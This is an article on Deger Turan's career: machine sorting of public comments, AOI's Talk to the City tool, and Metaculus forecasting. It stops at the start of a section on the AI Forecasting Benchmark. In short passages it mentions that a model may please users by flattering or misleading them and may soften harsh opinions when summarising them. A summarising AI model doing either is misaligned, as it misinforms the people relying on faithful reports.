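# Deger Turan: from the AI Objectives Institute to Metaculus

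## Who Deger Turan is, and his early work on reading public opinion by machine

Vehbi Deger Turan is a technology entrepreneur and the chief executive of Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from many people and combines them. Earlier he ran the AI Objectives Institute (AOI), a nonprofit research lab, and before that a company that sold data analysis to retailers. Much of his work has dealt with how to turn the opinions of very large numbers of people into something a decision-maker can use.

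His career in outline:

- Around 2016, as a student at Stanford University, he worked with the linguist and computer scientist Dan Jurafsky on comments that the public had sent to a US regulator.
- In 2018, after a brief stint as a software engineer at the data company Palantir, he launched Cerebra, which sold marketing analytics.
- After AOI's founder, the privacy technologist Peter Eckersley, died in September 2022, Turan took over the institute.
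- In 2024 he became chief executive of Metaculus.

The information about Turan's student work comes from his own account in a 2024 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling Superforecasting*. A VentureBeat news report, *Cerebra lands $15M to help companies analyze marketing data*, is the source for Palantir and the launch of Cerebra. *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development*, a short 2023 notice from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, covers his move to AOI. The Metaculus date comes from a Federation of American Scientists speaker biography, *Vehbi Deger Turan*.

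It is unclear whether he gave up the AOI presidency. That biography puts it in the past, but a 2024 podcast page, Consistently Candid's *#12 Deger Turan on all things forecasting*, lists him in both posts. MATS, a research training programme, does the same in its mentor listing, *Vehbi Deger Turan (Metaculus)*, directly above a biography that uses the past tense.

Turan calls his lifelong interest collective intelligence, which means combining many people's knowledge or views into something more useful than any one person's. In a classic example from 1906, some 800 visitors to an English country fair guessed the weight of an ox, and the statistician Francis Galton found that the middle guess was within one percent of the truth. Some people guess high and others low, so much of the error cancels. This works only if the errors are reasonably independent. If everyone has heard the same wrong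 number beforehand, the crowd will repeat it.

Opinions about what a government should do are harder to combine than guesses about an ox's weight. No measurement can settle them afterwards, and the average of "build it" and "don't" is not a position anyone holds. A useful summary of opinions has to show the positions people take, their reasons, and roughly how many people hold each position.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, applies to counting. It holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Turan told The Cognitive Revolution that he thought about this a lot as a student, because it was directly relevant to any agency's claim to have listened to "the public".

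### Two million comments

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US federal agencies, with some exceptions, to publish a proposed rule, let anyone send in written comments, and consider the relevant ones before making the rule final. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant objection. Because the procedure isn't a vote, a million letters that say only "I object" may add much less than one that points out a real flaw, which the agency can be required to answer. Think tanks, companies and lawyers routinely submit comments, and the Heritage Foundation keeps a running list of its scholars' submissions in *Comments on Federal Regulations*.

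For decades the number of public comments was manageable. Many rules with nationwide effect drew only dozens, until the E-Government Act of 2002 and the website regulations.gov let people comment in a few clicks (Corcoran, 2023). The Keystone XL oil pipeline then drew over 2.5 million comments, and the Clean Power Plan, a proposed environmental rule, drew over 4 million.

Turan's case was net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow some traffic, or charge more for it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has asked the public about it more than once. Turan says that he was working on the question in 2016, when the debate "was just taking off", and that there were 2 million comments. The proceeding that opened in 2014 fits this best. In August of that year the FCC released its largest-ever collection of public comments in bulk, and the Sunlight Foundation,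 a transparency group, spent three weeks cleaning and analysing it for *What can we learn from 800,000 public comments* (2014). By December about 1.65 million comments were available, and three Stanford students, Mao, Xia and Jeong (2014), worked with that many in *Understanding Comments Submitted to FCC on Net Neutrality*. The 2017 proceeding drew more than 22 million comments, but it had not begun in 2016. If Turan's date is a year out, he could mean an early count from that proceeding.

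At one minute a comment, 2 million comments would take one person almost 17 working years to read. They also included very different kinds of text. Turan lists form letters that people had copied from a campaign, text that bots had generated, and opinions that someone had taken the trouble to write but that were unsophisticated or had obvious gaps. He does not think an agency should throw the form letters out, because a person who reads a campaign's letter, agrees with it and sends it on has expressed a view. He wanted to know how much weight each kind should get, and his thesis treated this as a question of both law (what an agency should do under the Act) and technique.

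No copy of the thesis seems to be public, so its methods and results are known only from what he said in the interview eight years later. He said it was about using natural language processing, software that analyses human language, to support citizen participation in government. It opened with a passage from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Lanier warns that the machine can also pass because people have lowered their idea of what a person is. The warning is relevant to anyone planning to reduce 2 million letters to a handful of themes.

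### How the sorting works

Turan names clustering and topic modelling as the methods he tried. Both are forms of unsupervised learning: nobody tells the software in advance what the categories are. Take seven comments, all invented for this illustration:

1. "Keep the rules. My provider slowed my video calls."
2. "Keep the rules. My provider slowed my video calls."
3. "Families should pick the plan they like, not regulators."
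4. "Households should pick the package they like, not officials."
5. "Our bakery sells online and cannot pay for a fast lane."
6. "Small shops lose customers when big chains buy quicker websites."
7. "My town has one cable company. Give us a second one."

A search for identical text finds only one match, between comments 1 and 2. Clustering can also group comments that are merely similar. It turns each comment into a vector, a list of numbers that records which words occur in it, and measures how close the vectors are, often by cosine similarity. When no word repeats within a comment, this equals the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two lengths. Comments 3 and 4 have nine words each and share six, so they score $6/\sqrt{9 \times 9} \approx 0.67$. Comments 5 and 6 share no words and score zero. Software that groups comments scoring above 0.5 will put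 3 and 4 together, which looks right, since they read like one template with the nouns swapped. It will keep 5 and 6 apart, although a human reader can see that both writers fear for small businesses.

Topic modelling can often repair that second mistake. The usual method, latent Dirichlet allocation, assumes that each comment is a mixture of topics and that each topic is a set of probabilities over words. The chance of meeting word $w$ in comment $d$ is then

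$$P(w \mid d) = \sum_{k} P(w \mid k)\, P(k \mid d)$$

where $k$ runs over the topics. The software looks for values of both sets of probabilities that fit the words people actually wrote. With a million comments to go on, "bakery", "shops", "customers" and "sells" will tend to turn up in the same letters, so they end up with high probability under the same topic, and comments 5 and 6 both score highly on it. A person then reads the top words and gives the topic a name. A person usually chooses the number of topics too; Mao and colleagues summarised their 1.65 million comments in twenty.

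The standard model has two weaknesses that matter for an agency. It ignores word order and doesn't detect which side a writer is on, so it treats "keep the rules" and "scrap the rules" as nearly the same. It is also built to find what is common, so in a big docket it would probably group Comment 7, which asks for competition instead of either policy on offer, with the nearest large topic. Under the Act, though, a new argument may matter more than another copy of an old one.

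When the interviewer asked whether any of this had worked, Turan said yes but named no agency that had used the results. He said the methods were simple but "went a long way because people had no idea" what was in the pile. The techniques were not new, since the Sunlight Foundation and Mao's group had already applied language processing to comments from the 2014 proceeding. His work seems more distinctive in tying the sorting to the legal question of what an agency owes to each kind of comment.

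### What happened in 2017

The next net neutrality proceeding, on repealing the FCC's 2015 rules, drew 22 million comments. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2017) judged them impossible to get through with human labour alone, and warned that machine reading would bring its own problems.

In an analysis reported by Fortune, the data scientist Jeff Kao found that more than 17 million of the comments were duplicates or near-duplicates, many of them from legitimate mailing campaigns. Another 1.3 million looked varied, but software had generated them by swapping phrases in a single block of text, as in comments 3 and 4 above. The Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC comment process also apply to 2014*, which compared the two proceedings, put form letters at 90 percent of the 2017 total and found them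 harder to detect than in 2014, for the same reason. Jensen's later summary, in *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a total of 25 million comments, 18 million of them duplicates or fakes.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. If an agency or a newspaper counts comments, campaigns will produce comments. If analysts then count only distinct ones, campaigns have a reason to make copies look distinct, and by 2017 somebody had done so.

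After Kao removed the form letters and the fraudulent campaigns, about 800,000 comments remained, and 99.7 percent of them favoured keeping the rules, according to *#NetNeutrality*, a post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. That figure covers only people who cared enough to write in their own words, who are not a random sample of the public. The filter also removed the comments of every real person who had signed a campaign's letter. Turan's view of form letters implies that those people should still count for something.

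There is a case for going further than he does. *Public Pressure*, a study of why some agencies get so much mail, finds that most comments on US federal rules belong to organised campaigns and work more like signatures on a petition. Its author concludes that researchers should credit these comments to the lobbying effort behind them, and should not compare the quality of citizens' letters with that of lobbyists' letters. If that is right, an agency needs to know who organised the comments as well as what they say. The two approaches are compatible, because finding the template that comments share is usually the first step towards finding the campaign.

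Governments have since begun to use machine sorting in their routine work. City governments in more than 20 European countries have used CitizenLab, a participation platform that began clustering residents' written ideas for civil servants in 2019, according to the British innovation foundation Nesta. The advocacy group Public Citizen says some US federal agencies have recently used AI tools in rulemaking.

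### Cerebra

Turan told The Cognitive Revolution that his interest in working with federal agencies led him to build a startup "in this space". But the company that the trade press described in 2022, Cerebra of San Francisco, sold software to retail marketing and merchandising teams. FinSMEs (2022) reported on 9 February that Cerebra had raised $15 million in a round led by the investment firm Notion Capital. VentureBeat put the total raised at $16.5 million, reported 23 employees and 80 users, and described Turan as a founder at the venture fund Atomic.

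The software combined a shop's internal records, such as stock, returns and transactions, with outside material that included product reviews and social media posts. It then recommended how much of a product to stock, which discount to offer to which customers, and which misleading product description to fix because too many buyers were returning the item. According to Daily Research News, retailers could also use it to spot new products and to keep customers who might leave. Its use of outside text links it to the FCC work, since Turan said that Cerebra identified what resonated with a client's customers "and why". But a retailer has a much easier problem than a regulator. Turan said that every insight came with a financial effect, so a client could rank its options by money, while an agency with 2 million letters has no such common unit.

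His speaker biographies describe a grander business. The Federation of American Scientists' version, whose wording MATS repeats, describes Cerebra as forecasting shifts in public opinion and demand "for 300 million citizens", with governments, hedge funds and international retailers as users. The Foresight Institute's *Deger Turan* gives the same number but mentions "insights into public opinion trends" rather than forecasting. None of the three names a government or a fund, or explains what the 300 million counts. It could be the people whose posts and purchases the software processed, which would be consistent with 80 users. The press coverage from 2022 supports the retail business but does not mention the rest, so the 300 million figure is best treated as a claim by the company or Turan.

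### Two roads and a bridge

Drawing on the student project, Turan criticizes most surveys for offering fixed answers, often on a Likert scale, where people mark their agreement or satisfaction from, say, 1 to 7. His example is a survey that asks whether to build the road from A to B or from A to C. Some respondents may think the town needs a bridge, but he points out that nobody will learn this unless the survey leaves room for it. If 600 people out of 1,000 pick the first road and 400 the second, the survey will show that 60 percent want a road to B, even if most of the 1,000 would have preferred a bridge.

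Pollsters still have good reasons to use fixed answers. Asking a random sample of 1,000 people one question shows how the whole population would answer it, to within about three percentage points. Open comments from volunteers don't allow such an estimate, and they favour people who write easily and have the time. So open questions are better for finding out what the options are, and fixed ones for counting how many people want each. A town could sensibly ask the open question first and then put the bridge on the ballot.

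Turan thinks surveys still use fixed answers largely out of habit, because people assume that nobody can ask a large population open questions and make sense of the replies. He also thinks the machine should do more than sort replies and should help draw out what people want when they are not yet sure themselves. A topic model cannot do that because it has only what they have already written.

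## The AI Objectives Institute and Talk to the City, 2022 to 2024

Peter Eckersley became known for his work on internet privacy before he co-founded AOI. As chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, he helped create Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections. Around 2017 he turned to the risks of AI, according to the obituary *Peter Eckersley (1979-2022)*. In *About Peter Eckersley*, he described AOI as a new nonprofit "to work on artificial intelligence and transformations of capitalism", and himself as a co-founder and its chief scientist.

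The two subjects are related if both are seen as powerful systems that pursue a narrow target. A company that maximises profit and a machine that maximises a score can each damage whatever the target leaves out. IAPP reported that AOI's goal was to steer AI's objectives away from "single-minded, destructive forces", examples of which included the climate crisis and income inequality. AOI did not aim to slow AI down.

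Eckersley learned that he had cancer a week before he died. Turan told The Cognitive Revolution that Eckersley had been his mentor and friend, and that he started leading AOI after Eckersley's unexpected death. Turan gave no exact date, but he was in charge by March 2023. According to his Foresight Institute biography, Turan was AOI's first president and chief executive, which fits with Eckersley having held the title of chief scientist. The biography also credits Turan with building the team and raising money.

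The same biography says he developed Talk to the City, AOI's tool for summarising what large groups of people think. It was a team project, and an early product page, AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City*, names Bruno Marnette as team lead. AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), a technical description from May, lists Turan with six colleagues: Colleen McKenzie, Stacey Svetlichnaya, Brandon Perry, Emre Turan, Pawel Sisiak and Brittney Gallagher. Deger Turan says only that it was the project he worked on longest at AOI.

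The main funder on record is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In October 2023 it announced a recommended grant of $500,000 for Talk to the City and a second project, Moral Mirror (Future of Life Institute, *AI Objectives Institute*, 2023).

### Alignment as the people affected see it

AI alignment usually means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Turan described AOI's approach as sociotechnical, meaning that it studied systems people were already using and looked for technical changes that would lead a particular group to see a model as better aligned or more useful for its goals. AOI considered alignment for individuals, groups, and whole systems such as markets.

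He went further in a conversation with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, probably in autumn 2023. The transcript is *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. AOI had listed its aims as human flourishing, societal alignment and safe AI, in that order, and Turan said he thought safe AI was "trivial" once the first two were in place. He gave no argument for this, and it seems too strong, because people can be happy with a system that flatters or misleads them. Their approval is good evidence about things they can check themselves, such as whether a summary of their own opinion is right, but much weaker evidence about things they can't.

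Talk to the City is mostly about things people can check, which makes it a good fit for the approach.

### From open answers to a report

An organiser asks an open question, such as what a union's members most want to change at work, and uploads the replies as a spreadsheet. Recordings also work once speech software has turned them into text. Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, describe four steps, for which they used OpenAI's GPT-4 models:

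1. A language model reads all the replies and draws up a list of topics and subtopics.
2. It goes back through each reply, extracts the main claims, and files each one under a subtopic along with the words it came from.
3. It compares the claims within each subtopic and merges those that mean the same thing, keeping all the quotations.
4. The software sorts the topics by number of claims and builds a web page with charts. A reader can go from a topic to a claim to the original words, or to the right moment in a video.

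A language model would probably do better than the older methods on the seven invented comments about net neutrality. It would match the bakery and small-shops comments, which express the same worry with no words in common, and treat "keep the rules" and "scrap the rules" as opposites. It's harder to predict where the comment asking for a second cable company would go. If the model lists competition as a topic in step 1, the comment gets its own place. Otherwise, step 2 may put it under a topic that doesn't fit.

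The prototype that Turan showed in Taiwan instead extracted the arguments first (191 of them in one example). It then turned each argument into an embedding, a vector that reflects meaning and not just word counts, and clustered the embeddings. A language model labelled each cluster by its theme and by how it differed from the others. Turan explained that without the comparison, every cluster in a consultation about AI would probably be labelled "AI".

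The prototype also let users chat with a cluster as if it were a person. Turan doubted that the AI would represent a community accurately, and he noticed that people who tried the chat feature didn't know what to ask. In one project, AOI put some participants who disagreed in touch with each other, which he said "obviously worked". He suggested keeping the chat feature in a separate repository for experiments.

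The AI Objectives Institute says a report on about 100 paragraph-long replies usually costs less than $10. Organisers can edit the model's instructions, including the number of clusters and the suggested themes.

### Polis

Turan says Polis, an open-source opinion-mapping tool, probably influenced his thinking more than any other platform. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups people who vote alike. TIME reported that participants in a Taiwanese consultation on AI voted on whether governments should slow the technology down, among other things. Taiwan's best-known use of Polis came in 2015, when a civic project called vTaiwan consulted taxi drivers, Uber users and others on how to regulate ride-hailing.

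He complains that its statements have to be about as short as a tweet, which leaves little room for reasons, and that its results depend heavily on which statements come first. He told Tang that after about the first 20, there is "very little data" and the conclusions have already formed.

But open answers don't show how many people agree with a point, which Polis measures through votes. Suppose 30 of 200 union members bring up staffing. The organiser learns that 30 people care enough to mention it, but the other 170 might agree, disagree or never have thought about it. The organiser can use Polis to have them vote on the statement. Talk to the City and Polis therefore work well together, and one of AOI's first reports used Polis data and let readers filter arguments by level of consensus. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) mentions both as tools that could let more people take part in a deliberation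 with less loss of depth.

### Michigan, Taiwan and a union

In the summer of 2023, AOI ran its most careful test, which was also one of its smallest. It worked with Silent Cry, a nonprofit that serves formerly incarcerated people and their families, on interviews with 12 people in Michigan, ten of whom had been in prison. Talk to the City extracted 529 claims from about eight hours of video. Each participant reviewed the claims attributed to them, and together they flagged 26, or 4.9 percent.

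Turan and McKenzie call this a 5 percent error rate, but that figure includes 15 claims that were duplicates or that participants wanted removed for other reasons. The other 11 were mistakes, a rate of about 2 percent. Seven were inaccurate and four were under the wrong topic. AOI found no invented claims. In May 2024, it reported that up to 10 percent of the opinions in its reports so far were redundant or in the wrong place, so Michigan may have gone better than usual.

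The review also couldn't measure what the software left out. One woman could not find housing after prison and moved into an abandoned house because she felt safest there. She repaired it over the years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. No version of the report included this story among the quotations about housing. The model had reduced such accounts to a need for "better access to housing", which anyone could have written without doing the interviews. For a project meant to help lawmakers understand people's lives, this seems a worse failure than a few misfiled claims. Turan told Tang that the report reached members of Congress, though he didn't mention any effect on legislation.

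Talk to the City had a larger test in Taiwan, where the Taiwan AI Academy organised five workshops in 2023 on subjects including medical data and education. More than 400 participants gave over 2,000 opinions, and the tool found themes that cut across the workshops, such as the effects of AI on society and culture. Tang said in remarks on archive.tw, a transcript site, that senior researchers used to take "a month or so" to identify the clusters and divisions that the tool finds automatically. Several people who had used other tools told AOI and the ministry that this report gave them a better sense of context.

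The report was also long, with up to ten subtopics per topic. In one version, the model combined a comment about patients needing fewer hospital visits with one about fewer people accompanying patients there, and presented both as a claim about caregivers. Turan and McKenzie found that fewer topics make a report easier to skim but lead the model to merge ideas that only partly overlap.

They conclude that the tool "ensured that a broader spectrum of voices was heard". This goes beyond their evidence. The organisers had decided who would take part before the software was used, so at most it brought more of what those people said to readers. The paper doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. Taiwanese groups have also used the tool for other purposes, including a consultation on same-sex marriage and a comparison of presidential candidates' platforms.

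Turan's favourite example is a labour union concerned with veterans' health. He says the union had only 20 days to agree on a policy in its negotiations with the government, so members usually left the decision to their president. But the new president, Mark Smith, sent every member an open question. About 200 replied in the first round, some in Spanish or Tagalog, and within 24 hours Talk to the City had reduced the replies to four viewpoints. The union could then send these viewpoints back to the members for another round.

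This account rests on Turan's memory, and he did not say how many members the union had. One person could read 200 short replies in an afternoon, so the gain more likely came from handling several languages and being able to repeat the exercise the next day, which matters when there are only 20 days. The survey probably took place around mid-2024, since the June paper's abstract lists unions as a current use while its conclusion still calls them a promising next case.

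A trial with the Mina Foundation, which oversees a blockchain project, went less well. Fewer than half of the members responded, many voted without giving reasons, and the report was thin. Turan said AOI was working with "a couple of municipalities" in Japan through a company called Liquitous, but he did not name them or give any results.

AOI ran these evaluations itself. In May 2024 it was still comparing the tool with topic modelling and clustering, the methods from Turan's student days. A 5 percent error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how a cheaper method would have done on the same interviews.

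By then Turan had moved to Metaculus, but he took part in an AOI discussion on 6 May 2024, according to archive.tw's *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute* (2024), and said that summer that he tried to stay as involved as he could. The institute has continued since he left. Reletter's *AOI's Newsletter* lists an issue from February 2026, and Granted AI's undated grants listing, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, includes Future of Life Institute support for work with unions through Talk to the City. It is unclear how many organisations use the tool in 2026, or whether any government uses it routinely.

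### The argument of the paper with McKenzie

IE University in Madrid published Turan and McKenzie's paper in June 2024, in a series on AI and democracy. They argue that polls ask narrow questions and focus groups stay small because analysts can only read so much text. Language models ease this limit, in their view, because they can summarise a discussion while it is still going on and are cheap enough for groups that could never hire analysts. Turan and McKenzie also hope that models will eventually interview people, asking follow-up questions and pointing out things they haven't considered, although none of the paper's case studies tried this.

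Turan and McKenzie acknowledge a risk specific to this use. Developers train models to avoid giving offence, so a model may soften an opinion that the speaker meant to be harsh. A faithful report has to include views that many people consider immoral. They propose linking every summary to its source, comparing the model's summary with one written by a human, and asking participants to confirm that their own views are represented accurately.

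Only the Michigan project had every participant check their claims. An agency with 2 million comments couldn't do that, but it could check a random sample. If the true error rate is 5 percent, a sample of 400 claims will estimate it to within about two percentage points, however many claims there are. Finding omissions is harder, because someone has to read a sample of the original comments and look for what is missing.

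The paper's weakest argument is about neutrality. Turan and McKenzie say that a language model suits organisations without a hierarchy because, unlike a human analyst, it cannot benefit from the outcome. They concede that models have no objective frame of reference. But AOI also lets the person operating the model edit its instructions and suggest the main themes, which a union president could use to hide a complaint. Publishing the instructions and the raw replies with the report would make this much easier to catch.

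### Desirability

When Turan talks about what people want, he prefers the term "desirability" to "preference". He says that preferences change, that they can be circular, and that people may not know their own. *Scaling Deliberation @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, a Foresight Institute talk by McKenzie, raises similar problems with relying on votes.

The circles are easy to produce in a group. Suppose three residents rank a road, a bridge and a ferry:

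| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Road | Bridge | Ferry |
| B | Bridge | Ferry | Road |
| C | Ferry | Road | Bridge |

Two of the three prefer the road to the bridge, two prefer the bridge to the ferry, and two prefer the ferry to the road, so whichever one the town builds, a majority would have preferred another.

Asking what they want from the crossing may help. If all three mainly want to reach the hospital quickly, the question becomes which option is fastest, and an expert can answer it. If they want different things, the circle remains and someone still has to choose. A new word doesn't solve that problem, although it may prompt a better question.

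Turan would therefore have the public say which outcomes it wants, policymakers say which actions are possible, and experts estimate what each action would lead to. He told Tang that he could say what he wanted for biosecurity but had no idea what could be done about it. This division makes sense for biosecurity, but it fits badly with his story about the two roads, in which ordinary residents think of the bridge. Tang objected that individuals don't have preferences in isolation, because the same person will want different things as a member of different groups.

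### The consensus illusion

Turan worries that software for finding agreement will find worthless agreement. In his example, a consultation concludes that the community wants more bike lanes. But when someone asks whether to put one on a particular street, people say they didn't agree to that, and nobody wants any specific street made narrower. He calls this the consensus illusion. Consensus brings power, so people have a reason to support the vaguest statement that will attract a majority, and the resulting policy doesn't address the problem.

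If a town has five equally large neighbourhoods and everyone wants bike lanes anywhere except in their own, "We need more bike lanes" gets 100 percent support, while a lane in any given neighbourhood gets 80 percent. Software that ranks statements by agreement will put the general statement first, even though it is useless. But 80 percent is still a large majority, so a council that decided by vote could build all five lanes. The damage therefore comes from treating agreement as the goal and then requiring it before anyone acts.

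He was criticising a 2022 DeepMind paper on fine-tuning language models to find agreement among people with diverse preferences, though he called the paper great and said Talk to the City had adopted some of its techniques. The DeepMind system drafts statements and predicts how strongly each member of a group will endorse them, but neither step rewards a statement for being specific. A later DeepMind system, the Habermas Machine, adds a round in which people criticise the draft and the model revises it, so a resident can at least object that the text avoids the question of where the lanes will go. Much also depends on what the organiser asks, because a group that has to choose between two named streets can't just agree on "more lanes".

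Turan's own paper contains some of the best evidence for the other side. It praises Common Ground for Action, a video discussion tool, for reaching 75 percent agreement among participants. It also credits Remesh, a platform for large online dialogues, with helping to produce a ceasefire in Libya in 2020 after a week of deliberation. The ceasefire surely had military and diplomatic causes as well, but even a vague agreement can be valuable in a war, because the alternative is more fighting. The Mina Foundation planned a procedure, with Talk to the City as one component, that would reject any proposal without near-consensus after two rounds. That rule would block each of the five bike lanes if the threshold were above 80 percent.

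Turan instead wants software that states clashing views accurately and looks for the crux, the underlying belief that would change both sides' minds if it turned out to be false. A crux is a point of disagreement, unlike a "bridging statement", which both sides already accept, though Tang treated the two as roughly the same. Finding the crux can reveal differences between people who share a label. Turan recalls a study, though not its title, that asked respondents how many people they would wrongly admit to a country to avoid turning away one who deserved to come in. Some self-described liberals said five and others said 300.

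Cruxes help most when people disagree about facts. If residents think a bike lane will ruin the local shops, evidence from other streets might change their minds. In the five neighbourhoods, though, everyone may agree on the facts and still prefer that somebody else lose the parking spaces. The council then has to bargain, perhaps by offering to build all five lanes at once or to compensate the streets that go first.

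## Chief executive of Metaculus since 2024

Turan's predecessor, Gaia Dempsey, announced his appointment as chief executive of Metaculus on 18 April 2024. He appears to still hold the post, since the Foresight Institute listed him as chief executive in September 2026. In February 2026 he introduced FutureEval, the new name for the site's work on AI forecasting, according to a Metaculus news list.

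Turan told The Cognitive Revolution that his work at AOI had left a gap, because even a perfect account of what people want, with every disagreement mapped, doesn't show which action would achieve it. Conversations with Dempsey about that problem led to his job at Metaculus.

Turan would divide labour between the public, policymakers and experts, with forecasters working alongside the experts. In one of his examples, a city has an extra $5 million for homelessness. Residents might want fewer people sleeping outside within two years, and officials might propose either two new buildings or a lobbying campaign. Forecasters would then estimate the result of each.

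Turan had assigned the public the role of deciding which outcomes matter, but whoever writes the forecasting questions also decides this. For example, a forecast of how many people will sleep outside won't show whether the others found homes or went to jail, unless someone writes a question about that.

### Combining and scoring forecasts

Metaculus shows a community prediction for each question, which combines every participant's latest forecast and gives more weight to recent ones. Turan described the result for a yes-or-no question as a weighted mean, but Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, published in September 2026, calls it a weighted median. If five equally recent forecasts are 10, 60, 62, 65 and 70 percent, the mean is about 53 and the median is 62. The median reduces the influence of one careless forecast, but also that of a lone dissenter who is right. Turan said that for paying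 clients, Metaculus also considers each forecaster's track record.

The site's baseline score compares a forecast with a coin flip. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question earns 0, the best possible score is +99.9 and the worst is −897. This formula fits those values:

$$\text{score} = 100\,(1 + \log_2 p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who says 80 percent scores about +68 if the event happens. If it doesn't, $p$ is 20 percent and the score is about −132.

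Because of the heavy penalty, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 80 percent and reports it can expect $0.8 \times 68 - 0.2 \times 132 \approx 28$ points. Reporting 90 percent would lower the expected score to about 21, and reporting 70 percent would lower it to about 24.

Turan calls Metaculus "Wikipedia about the future" rather than a prediction market. On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price works as a probability. A trader who agrees with the current price of 60 percent gains nothing by trading, so the market does not record her agreement. On Metaculus, she can enter 60 percent and earn points for it. Turan says the site's purpose is epistemic security, roughly a society's ability to form reliable beliefs that people can check.

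He also contrasts Metaculus with markets because markets are zero-sum. This is less convincing, since Metaculus tournaments use peer scores, which compare each forecaster with the others on the same question and always add up to zero. A competitor for prize money has some reason not to share a good source, as a trader does. Metaculus partly offsets this by hiring people with strong records as pro forecasters and paying them to explain their reasoning as well as to forecast. The pro forecasters' clients have included federal agencies, retailers and hedge funds.

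Turan also admits that someone who simply repeats the community prediction will do pretty well in a tournament but add no independent information. He wants people to do their own research before they see that prediction, for the same reason that visitors guessing the weight of an ox shouldn't hear each other's guesses.

### Usefulness before accuracy

Turan thinks forecasts are already accurate enough for much wider use, and that they aren't used more because few of them help people make decisions. He recalls showing a Taiwanese official a forecast about whether China would challenge the island's electricity grid. The probability had just jumped from 30 to 40 percent, with no comments explaining the change. The official said he couldn't take the forecast into account without knowing why it had changed.

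Turan says that in January 2020, when most people expected little from COVID, Metaculus was predicting more than 100,000 infections. A user in Ukraine wrote that he had moved from Kyiv to Lviv on 13 February 2022, eleven days before the full-scale invasion, entirely because of a Metaculus question. Success stories like these can't show how often people acted on a forecast and regretted it. Turan himself says that usefulness is "almost always anecdotal".

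A simpler explanation for why so few organisations use forecasts is that good ones were expensive and covered too few questions. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of top forecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks, while public sites covered only a small sample of questions of general interest. Cheap AI forecasts should spread quickly if cost was the main obstacle, but if Turan is right, organisations will mostly ignore those too until someone ties them to a decision.

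His main remedy is the conditional forecast, which estimates what will happen if someone takes a given action. Users could already create pairs of conditional questions before he arrived, as an earlier Metaculus newsletter shows. He wanted to use them to make decisions, even when a question would probably never resolve, such as what San Francisco would gain by spending $70 million on public transport. Forecasters earn no points on a question if its condition is never met, so Turan suggested asking pro forecasters to answer these questions for their strategic value.

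A deeper problem with conditional forecasts is that they may not show what a decision would cause. Suppose forecasters give a 60 percent chance that ridership will rise if the city spends the money, and 40 percent if it doesn't. The spending may not explain the 20-point gap, because a city that can find $70 million probably has a growing economy, where more people would be travelling anyway. Asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides the budget would remove this problem, but nobody could then check the answer. Alexander puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, so Turan seems to have picked a hard problem that still matters.

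### What he planned and what Metaculus built

In June 2024, Turan (2024) announced that Metaculus would publish its source code in the third quarter. Staff had discussed the idea before he joined, but worried about security and forecasters gaming the scores. He argued that the new scoring system had run for some time without trouble, and that outsiders could audit and improve the code. He kept the option of selling proprietary products to businesses.

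One developer of open-source forecasting tools welcomed the decision but doubted that others would reuse the code, because he expected it to be a single large program that would be hard to take apart. By February 2025 Metaculus had rewritten and released the code. Metaculus (2025) reported that about a third of the people contributing code came from outside and that a dozen organisations had made their own copies. Making a copy takes one click, so the copies don't show whether anyone was running a separate site. In late 2026, Metaculus (2026) was offering private instances as a service, which suggests that some organisations want their own version but would rather pay for it than set it up themselves.

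Turan's most ambitious plan was for "mini-Metaculuses", each devoted to a goal such as reducing microplastics. Small questions would feed into larger ones, and the site would show which answers would be most useful. By early 2025, Metaculus had 40 volunteer-run communities, most of them unlisted. Its examples included college courses, student forecasting teams and policy podcasts. These communities make it easier to write questions, but they are more modest than Turan's plan because they bring people together around a shared interest rather than model how to solve a particular problem.

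He also wanted indexes, which combine forecasts on many precise questions to measure something vague. The first, on how ready the world is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), had appeared by February 2025. Each question in an index has a weight and a direction, so a rising forecast can push the total up or down. A badly worded question matters less in an index than it would alone. But someone has to choose the weights, and two people who agree on every forecast could build indexes that move in opposite directions.

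In partnership with Metaculus, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included combined probability estimates in its respiratory disease outlook for the first time in 2024–25, and eight pro forecasters supplied it with regular analysis. A contest with the investment firm Bridgewater drew over 17,000 registrations, more than ten times the previous year's number. For the 2024 US election, Metaculus asked what would follow if each candidate won, and the forecasts for Russian territorial gains in Ukraine differed sharply depending on the winner. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.75 million in funding for the platform that year (*Metaculus Platform Development 2024*, 2024).

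Turan had called transparent reasoning one of his core projects. By August 2026, readers could search written reasons for forecasts about American democracy in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a page from the academic group Bright Line Watch. The page set forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community beside those of three AI companies, whose systems supplied the reasons.

### The AI Forecasting Benchmark

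Turan told The Cognitive Revolution that human attention limited how many questions Metaculus could forecast. If it launched 10,000 questions a day, people couldn't give them serious thought. He used the AI Forecasting Benchmark to find out whether bots were good enough to do so.

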